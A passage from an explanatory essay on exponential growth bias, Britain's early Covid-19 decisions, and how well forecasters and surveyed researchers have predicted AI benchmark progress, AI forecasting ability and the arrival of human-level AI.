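The wording also changed how useful precautions seemed. In the same scenario, measures such as hand-washing and distancing would slow the doubling time to eight days and avoid about 985,000 cases in the first month. Students who saw growth rates thought the measures would avoid 8,600 cases. When asked how much time the measures would gain, the median student who saw doubling times correctly answered fifty days. A government that wants support for early action should therefore probably say that the measures would gain seven weeks, which most people can judge, rather than quote a daily growth rate.

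The evidence is mixed on whether logarithmic charts help people judge exponential growth. On an ordinary scale, an exponential curve looks flat and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount, it is a straight line. Participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) underestimated growth most when they saw an ordinary scale and a later stage of the epidemic, and came close to the correct values with a logarithmic scale. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), people overestimated future growth on the logarithmic scale and had trouble reading current values from it.

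### Britain in February and March 2020

Britain's decisions are a good test of how much this matters because a parliamentary investigation and then a public inquiry examined them in detail. The country had 23 confirmed cases at the end of February, which the inquiry later called a lost month. The next three weeks went as follows.

| Date | Confirmed cases | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
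| 3 March | 51 | Published a plan to contain the virus, then delay it |
| 12 March | 590 | Asked people with symptoms to stay home for a week; ended most testing outside hospitals |
| 16 March | 1,543 | Asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and travel |
| 20 March | 3,983 | Closed schools, pubs and restaurants |
| 23 March | 6,650 | Ordered people to stay at home |

Confirmed cases doubled seven times in those twenty days. If infections keep growing until a lockdown takes hold and then shrink at a fixed rate, the size of the whole wave is proportional to the number of infections on the day the lockdown takes hold. Waiting one more doubling time therefore doubles the wave and roughly doubles the deaths, even when the numbers still look small.

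The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told MPs in June 2020 that the epidemic had been doubling every three to four days before lockdown, and that acting a week earlier would have at least halved the death toll. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report (2025) cites a similar figure from counterfactual modelling, which estimated that a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, a reduction of 48%. A week was about two doubling times, so doubling alone would suggest a reduction of three-quarters. The estimate is probably lower because people had already begun to avoid one another after the advice of 16 March.

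Ministers may have waited because they couldn't picture a doubling, which some leaders did find hard. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that on a call with his European counterparts, one of them said their country's leader had enormous trouble with exponential curves, and everyone laughed because it was true in every country.

The scientists who advised ministers understood exponential growth, but they had the wrong doubling time. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, warned that cases could double every five or six days. A week later his advisers put the doubling time for intensive-care patients at three to four days. Over two weeks, doubling every five and a half days multiplies cases by about six, while doubling every three and a half days multiplies them by sixteen. The modellers also received their data five to seven days late,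 and the epidemic doubled once or twice in that time.

Many of those involved also had reasons to wait. Two House of Commons committees concluded in *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021) that the slow and gradual approach was a deliberate policy the scientific advisers had proposed. Some advisers worried that suppressing the first wave would bring a worse one in winter, and that people would not put up with restrictions for long. Someone who understood exponential growth perfectly could hold both views. Poor data and these reasons for waiting seem to explain more of the delay than exponential growth bias does, though a leader with a better intuition for doubling might have questioned the policy sooner.

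### Anchoring, recent calm and science fiction

Anchoring is the best supported of the other explanations for why people expect too little change. People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which students had five seconds to estimate a product. For 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, the median guess was 512. For the same numbers in the opposite order, it was 2,250, presumably because the first few steps gave a larger figure to start from. The correct answer is 40,320. People make a similar mistake with compound growth when they work out a step or two and then don't go far enough beyond it. Anchoring has also replicated well. In 2014, a large project led by Richard Klein tested it with other questions and found it in dozens of samples.

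Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat recent stability as normal. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by sampling outcomes. The sampling group gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many of them had hardly seen one. A country that has had no severe pandemic for decades is in a similar position. But these experiments concern rare shocks, so they provide little evidence about how people judge a trend that has grown visibly for years, such as the growth of solar power.

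People also say that the public dismisses some risks, including those from advanced AI, because they sound like science fiction. This claim seems to rest on anecdote, and related experiments, if anything, point the other way. When Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story about a murder in a shopping mall (*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, 2000), readers who became absorbed in it moved towards the beliefs it implied, and it made no clear difference whether the researchers called it fact or fiction. Politicians might still avoid a subject for fear of sounding silly, but testing that would require a different kind of experiment.

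### How far this carries over to technology

Most of these experiments have a right answer because the researchers decided how the quantity would grow, but nobody decides that for a technology. A participant who doubted that the pollution index would rise about 150-fold in five years was wrong in the experiment, though they would very likely have been right about any real country.

Even Covid-19 cases did not keep doubling every three days for long. In the third experiment by Lammers and colleagues, a participant who compounded correctly would have multiplied the number of cases by 32 over fifteen days. Confirmed American cases rose about eightfold in the fifteen days after 24 March, as people stayed at home and businesses closed. The correct calculation was therefore four times too high as a prediction, though it was the right one for somebody deciding whether to stay at home. Technology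 forecasts also need to separate where a trend leads if it continues from whether it will continue.

The bias is also a poor explanation for mistakes by professionals who use spreadsheets to calculate growth. The IEA's modellers calculated solar's exponential growth themselves. Telling them the doubling time would not have helped, because they did not expect the growth to last.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested exponential growth bias on AI or any other technological trend. A good experiment would need to collect forecasts in advance and score them against what happened, because scoring them against a perfect exponential would count any sensible doubt that the growth will continue as a mistake. Asking people separately how long they expect the growth to last would also help.

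For AI, researchers still dispute the shape of the curve. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. It reported that this length, called the 50% time horizon, had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster more recently. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that the curve had already passed its steepest point. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and did not offer their own fit as a rigorous forecast.

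Later results make that S-curve look doubtful. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest results don't show whether growth is slowing. Ge and colleagues' broader warning about exponential forecasts still applies.

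Extending the curve confidently also causes problems. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects a seven-month doubling time forward to 2030 and gets a system about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, though it notes that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. "5,000 times more capable" is hard to interpret and sounds absurd. METR put GPT-4's time horizon at about three and a half minutes, so multiplying it by 5,000 gives a little over seven working weeks. Readers might dismiss the first figure but take the second seriously, although both come from the same seven-month doubling.

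## Forecasting contests on AI progress, 2021 to 2026

The fairest way to test forecasts about AI is to record them and compare them with what happens. Several groups have done this since 2021, mostly with forecasts for one to three years ahead. Their forecasters usually underestimated how fast AI systems' benchmark scores would rise, but erred in both directions on other questions about AI.

### A record score on the last day

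In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems on which most people would score below 50%, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

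The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and more than 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI systems had made nearly four years of expected progress in one. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best system scored about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tail of the forecasts. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a benchmark for recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower on one for classifying images altered to fool the system.

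Google published the record MATH score on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline fallen a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason not to read much into the size of any single miss, though one day would have made little difference to a government planning for 2023.

Hypermind's website limited how wide the forecasters' ranges could be. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought this limit might account for his miss on MMLU but not for his miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the range. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

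Scores on a new benchmark are often low partly because few people have worked on it yet. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a system can guess the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A forecaster who knew of a few such cases would probably have forecast a much wider range of scores on MATH.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, which proved accurate. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU for the second time. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out then that combining the methods of two existing systems would have given 74.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4 later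 scored about 86%.

The result also depended on the rules. Steinhardt's question excluded systems that used a calculator, because the human test-takers hadn't had one. By August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached 84.3% on MATH, but that score didn't count under this rule.

### Two biases that cancel out

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus, some reaching more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved, and Open Philanthropy (2023) checked whether the crowd's forecasts were biased in either direction. A histogram of where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was consistent with the flat shape expected of calibrated forecasts.

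The analyst got a different result after sorting the questions by subject. Metaculus forecasts had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could have been chance.

Opposite biases can produce a perfectly flat histogram when someone pools them. Suppose half the questions have outcomes concentrated towards the top, with density 2*u* at each point *u* between 0 and 1, and the other half have the mirror image, 2(1 − *u*). Together they give

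$$\tfrac12\cdot 2u+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-u)=1.$$

The forecasters showed no overall bias in this tournament, but that result depends on the mix of questions. With more questions about benchmarks and fewer about paper counts, the same forecasters would have looked too cautious.

The overestimates are harder to interpret. Several computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers that appear in six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But when the crowd expected too much, it was often badly wrong. More of those outcomes fell below the 10th percentile of its forecasts than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts had been calibrated, the higher range would have held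 four times as many outcomes as the lower one.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The best-known contest is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, biological weapons and nuclear war. (The institute gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in one series of posts, and the reverse elsewhere.) Participants debated their forecasts and could earn money for persuading one another, but they rarely changed each other's minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

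Most of the 172 questions concern 2030 or later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 that have resolved. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The 2024 score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
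| The 2024 score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across the four, superforecasters averaged 9.7% and experts averaged 24.6%. Better language models drove all four results, so the surprises are not independent, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts on every one.

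Both groups did badly on the olympiad. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The figures for the gold medal are

$$(1-0.023)^2\approx0.95\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-0.086)^2\approx0.84.$$

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts gave a gold medal almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their score was nearly as bad.

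Forecasters overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

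Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

This result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it might seem to, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well for such questions, but it would have failed completely on MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts also raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made the group slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but still no more accurate than the trend.

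### Why the generalists missed by more

Some superforecasters apparently didn't know that Google had announced a score of 50.3% on the MATH benchmark on 30 June 2022. In the tournament's first stage, around July, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 at 55%. The AI experts' early forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had seen the announcement. By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress. But both groups' final forecasts were lower than the Metaculus crowd's a year later, so missing one announcement can't fully explain the low forecasts.

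Good forecasting habits probably explain some of the rest. Forecasters with strong records usually start from how often something has happened before, and they distrust claims that this time is different. The success of the no-change rule shows why this works on most questions. But a benchmark less than two years old had almost no history to start from, and its early scores were low mainly because little effort had gone into raising them.

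A similar mistake appears in the written explanations that some respondents gave in a later survey on AI in 2025. They greatly underestimated scores on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, read their explanations and found that many had remarked on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores. Others had expected AI developers to keep quiet about a high score because it would invite scrutiny.

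The contest results don't show that specialists understand AI progress and generalists don't. The experts who finished the 2022 tournament were not a random sample of specialists. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where people take rapid AI progress seriously, as had 9% of the superforecasters. Steinhardt had the impression in 2022 that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. When his group released MATH, someone told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

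### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast the coming year. It recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These respondents had unusually high expectations of AI, which makes their forecasts useful to test, because most other people probably underestimate whatever this group underestimates.

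| Question | Figure when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
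| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified, and low on Cybench and OSWorld. Some of this accuracy was luck, because while the survey was open OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made after it was about 10% above.

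Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. An average of 81% of these ranges did so across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. The benchmark figure is very close to the ideal 80%, but the several hundred ranges all covered the same five outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence of good calibration than ranges for several hundred separate outcomes would be.

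The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the AI Digest gave respondents an old figure. The $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent simply multiplied the figure on the page, the error splits into two nearly equal parts:

$$\frac{30.4}{16}\approx\frac{6.4}{4.7}\times\frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7}\approx1.36\times1.40.$$

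The first factor is the outdated starting point. The second comes from expecting revenue to grow 3.4-fold when it grew 4.75-fold. According to Epoch AI, many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple.

But they overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Some expected job losses and worries about safety to make AI a major public concern in 2025, but the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem barely changed. Epoch AI compares this with the complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their own technology.

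### Time horizons and the expert panel

Most benchmarks stop being useful once AI systems solve nearly all of the tasks. METR's time horizon, which came up earlier in connection with exponential curves, has no fixed maximum in principle. METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then run an AI system on the tasks and fit a curve of roughly this form:

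$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* measures how sharply the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, and it is always shorter. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

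The Forecasting Research Institute asks about this measure in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the wave began, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

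The public's median forecast was therefore already too low before the survey ended, and the other two medians were less than half an hour above the latest result, with nearly eight months to go. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run figure. The median expert seems to have expected growth to slow from its recent rate to that older pace.

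Forecasts of when the 80% horizon will reach eight hours also look slow. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Starting from Mythos Preview's figure, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Superforecasters expected the fastest progress of the three groups, the reverse of what happened with MATH in 2022, so their caution about AI was not permanent.

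The panel made an even larger error on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so the progress expected to take five years apparently took a few weeks.

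However, a reader of that post pointed out that the set had only fifteen problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more out of fifteen about one time in twenty, and more than one company was trying. The experts' forecasts were still too low, because the question will resolve to at least 33%, but fifteen problems are too few to show that AI made five years of progress in programming.

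Specialists in other subjects can also misjudge AI. Epoch AI points to a study in which biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biological work. The experts expected AI to match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in 2030 or later, but one model appears to have done it in 2025. This was a written test, so it doesn't show that a beginner with the same model could grow a virus.

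### Why a missed score is not a missed effect

Nearly all of the large underestimates above concern performance on benchmarks, where tasks usually have clear instructions and answers that can be checked quickly. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench, for example, consists of seven tidy problems, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A system can exceed the human level on RE-Bench without being able to run a research project, so a forecaster who was wrong about the score has learned little about when AI will be able to run one.

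Forecasters often treated benchmark results and AI's wider effects as separate questions. AI Digest respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks such machines are decades away. He and people who expect them soon disagree largely about what benchmarks mean, so a higher score than expected would not settle the disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions was also almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

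The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high within the year, and it did. Many argued in their written reasons that a model was unlikely to devise a truly new threat. They were probably right, but the rating could also rise if a model gave useful help to someone with basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 reached that point. The forecasters misjudged what a model could do, even though they were not asked to predict an attack.

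Revenue is the main exception. It depends on customers finding the systems useful, and even a group of AI enthusiasts expected only half of what the companies earned. Anyone who cites the public's lack of concern as evidence that AI's effects always lag behind its test scores also needs to explain this revenue.

### When AI would match the best human forecasters

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared both guesses with results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters. Every two weeks, AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no questions about future events for the benchmark. Half the questions come from data series such as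 inflation rates, and half from prediction markets and similar sites.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.081 and the best AI system's was 0.101. AI systems' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. A straight line through those scores projected that AI systems would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

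On market questions, the researchers showed the AI systems the current market price, and some systems relied on it. GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. Repeating the price is a sensible way to get a good score, but it shows little about whether GPT-4.5 could forecast an event that no market covered.

In early 2026 the institute's panel gave later dates than the straight-line projection. The median forecast for when AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) shows that many of those who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. One forecaster remarked that, with enough AI entries, some entry would eventually beat the score by chance. Metaculus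 (2026) projected that AI would surpass Metaculus's team of professional forecasters, known as Pros, by mid-2027.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the *p*-values for the xAI and DeepMind entries, between 0.14 and 0.16, were low enough that a real gap is quite possible.

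Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the superforecasters had last answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, so a statistical adjustment has to account for two years of different questions. They had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier experiments had shown that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. Many of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, were easy to answer from databases. Nobody had checked whether the leading systems were still copying prices.

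Good Judgment has a stake in the answer, but its first two objections are sound. The institute says that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. The complaint about sports questions is weaker, because the superforecasters could have looked up the same data. A few months earlier, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) had described the superforecasters' large lead on market questions as the one that mattered most to its clients, but Cassi's system had eliminated that lead by July.

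Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having ten of its Pros answer the same new questions as the AI systems. In the spring tournament, 173 bots, most from outside developers, answered 297 scored questions (Metaculus, 2026). In each tournament, Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecasts with those of a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

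| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots fell further behind in the first half of 2025, but by the spring of 2026 they had almost caught up. Good Judgment had cited the Pros' large leads in its reply to the parity claim, but Metaculus could not confirm any lead that spring. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that no lead could be confirmed for the summer either, with a *p*-value of 0.935. A calculation from that figure indicates that the data are compatible with a true lead of about six points for either side.

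Four of the ten Pros still did better than every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12 points. But Pros took only six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring.

Other results are slightly more favorable to AI. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in early September. Each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that they now come close, though he works with one of the companies that build them.

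Silver's estimate of 10 to 15 years already looks much too long. Cowen's guess and the straight-line projection look about right, at least for short yes-or-no questions. The panel's dates are harder to score because it predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters, and so far AI has only matched them.

AI systems may still be much worse at the forecasts that governments need most, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there believed it was still behind the top superforecasters and were preparing a new test to measure the gap.

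## Predicted dates for human-level AI, by experts and the public

The forecasting contests mostly cover the next few years. Anyone planning schools or pensions also wants to know when AI will match people at nearly everything, and researchers have offered dates for that since the 1950s. The early dates passed without human-level AI. The newer ones depend heavily on how the question is worded, and nobody can check their accuracy yet.

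### Simon, Minsky and the predictions that failed

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he denied having said it.

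Both men had seen programs prove theorems in logic, a task most people find hard. They seem to have assumed that programs would soon be able to do things people find easy, such as recognising a chair.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the prediction was made. They reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

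Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts, which people still cite, rests on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a spreadsheet column about how each person had arrived at a prediction. The study therefore can't show whether experts predict AI better than laypeople do.

The record of failed predictions is also one-sided. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, at least by the usual definitions, so the only predictions that can be shown wrong so far are those that gave too early a date. Someone who said in 1970 that it would take until 2150 may turn out to be far more wrong than Simon, but nobody can show that today.

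### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the researchers fit a curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each person's answers and average the curves:

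$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which is not necessarily the date that the middle respondent would give.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

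The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates come from Grace and colleagues, except for the latest survey, where they come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The preliminary *2022 AI expert survey results* gave 2059 as the predicted date in the 2022 survey, and Portfolio repeats that date.

The predicted date moved 19 years earlier between the surveys. Portfolio emphasises the larger fall in the wait, from 45 years to 18, which includes the eight years that passed between the surveys. Most of the shift in the date happened between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT came out in that period and may have changed people's minds. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

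Forecasts for individual tasks changed less. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved earlier by one year on average. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 now had later dates than they did then. Researchers in 2016 had apparently been too optimistic about many specific tasks, even though their colleagues came to see their date for all tasks as too late.

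The latest survey has some limits. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

### All tasks and all occupations

The last column of the table comes from asking a different random group of respondents about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the predicted date for this was 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. In the December 2024 survey, it was 56 years later. These gaps are inconsistent with the definitions, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to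 do every occupation.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents expect AI to surpass people at everything and then go unused for generations. Probably hardly anyone does, since each person answered only one of the two questions. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may remind people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't.

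It is tempting to explain the gap by saying that one question is about capability and the other about adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, do this when they write that full automation requires economic deployment. But the question told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", exactly as the other one did. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and human researchers checked it.)

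The format of the answer also affects the forecast. In 2023, respondents who named the year in which the probability would reach 50% put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Someone quoting AI researchers that autumn could therefore have taken a date of about 2040, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey.

Small changes in definition may matter as much. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The percentages are rough because the online poll was small. But doing "a wide range"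 of tasks is a much easier standard than doing every task, so it's unsurprising that many respondents thought AI had met it.

### The expert panel's dates

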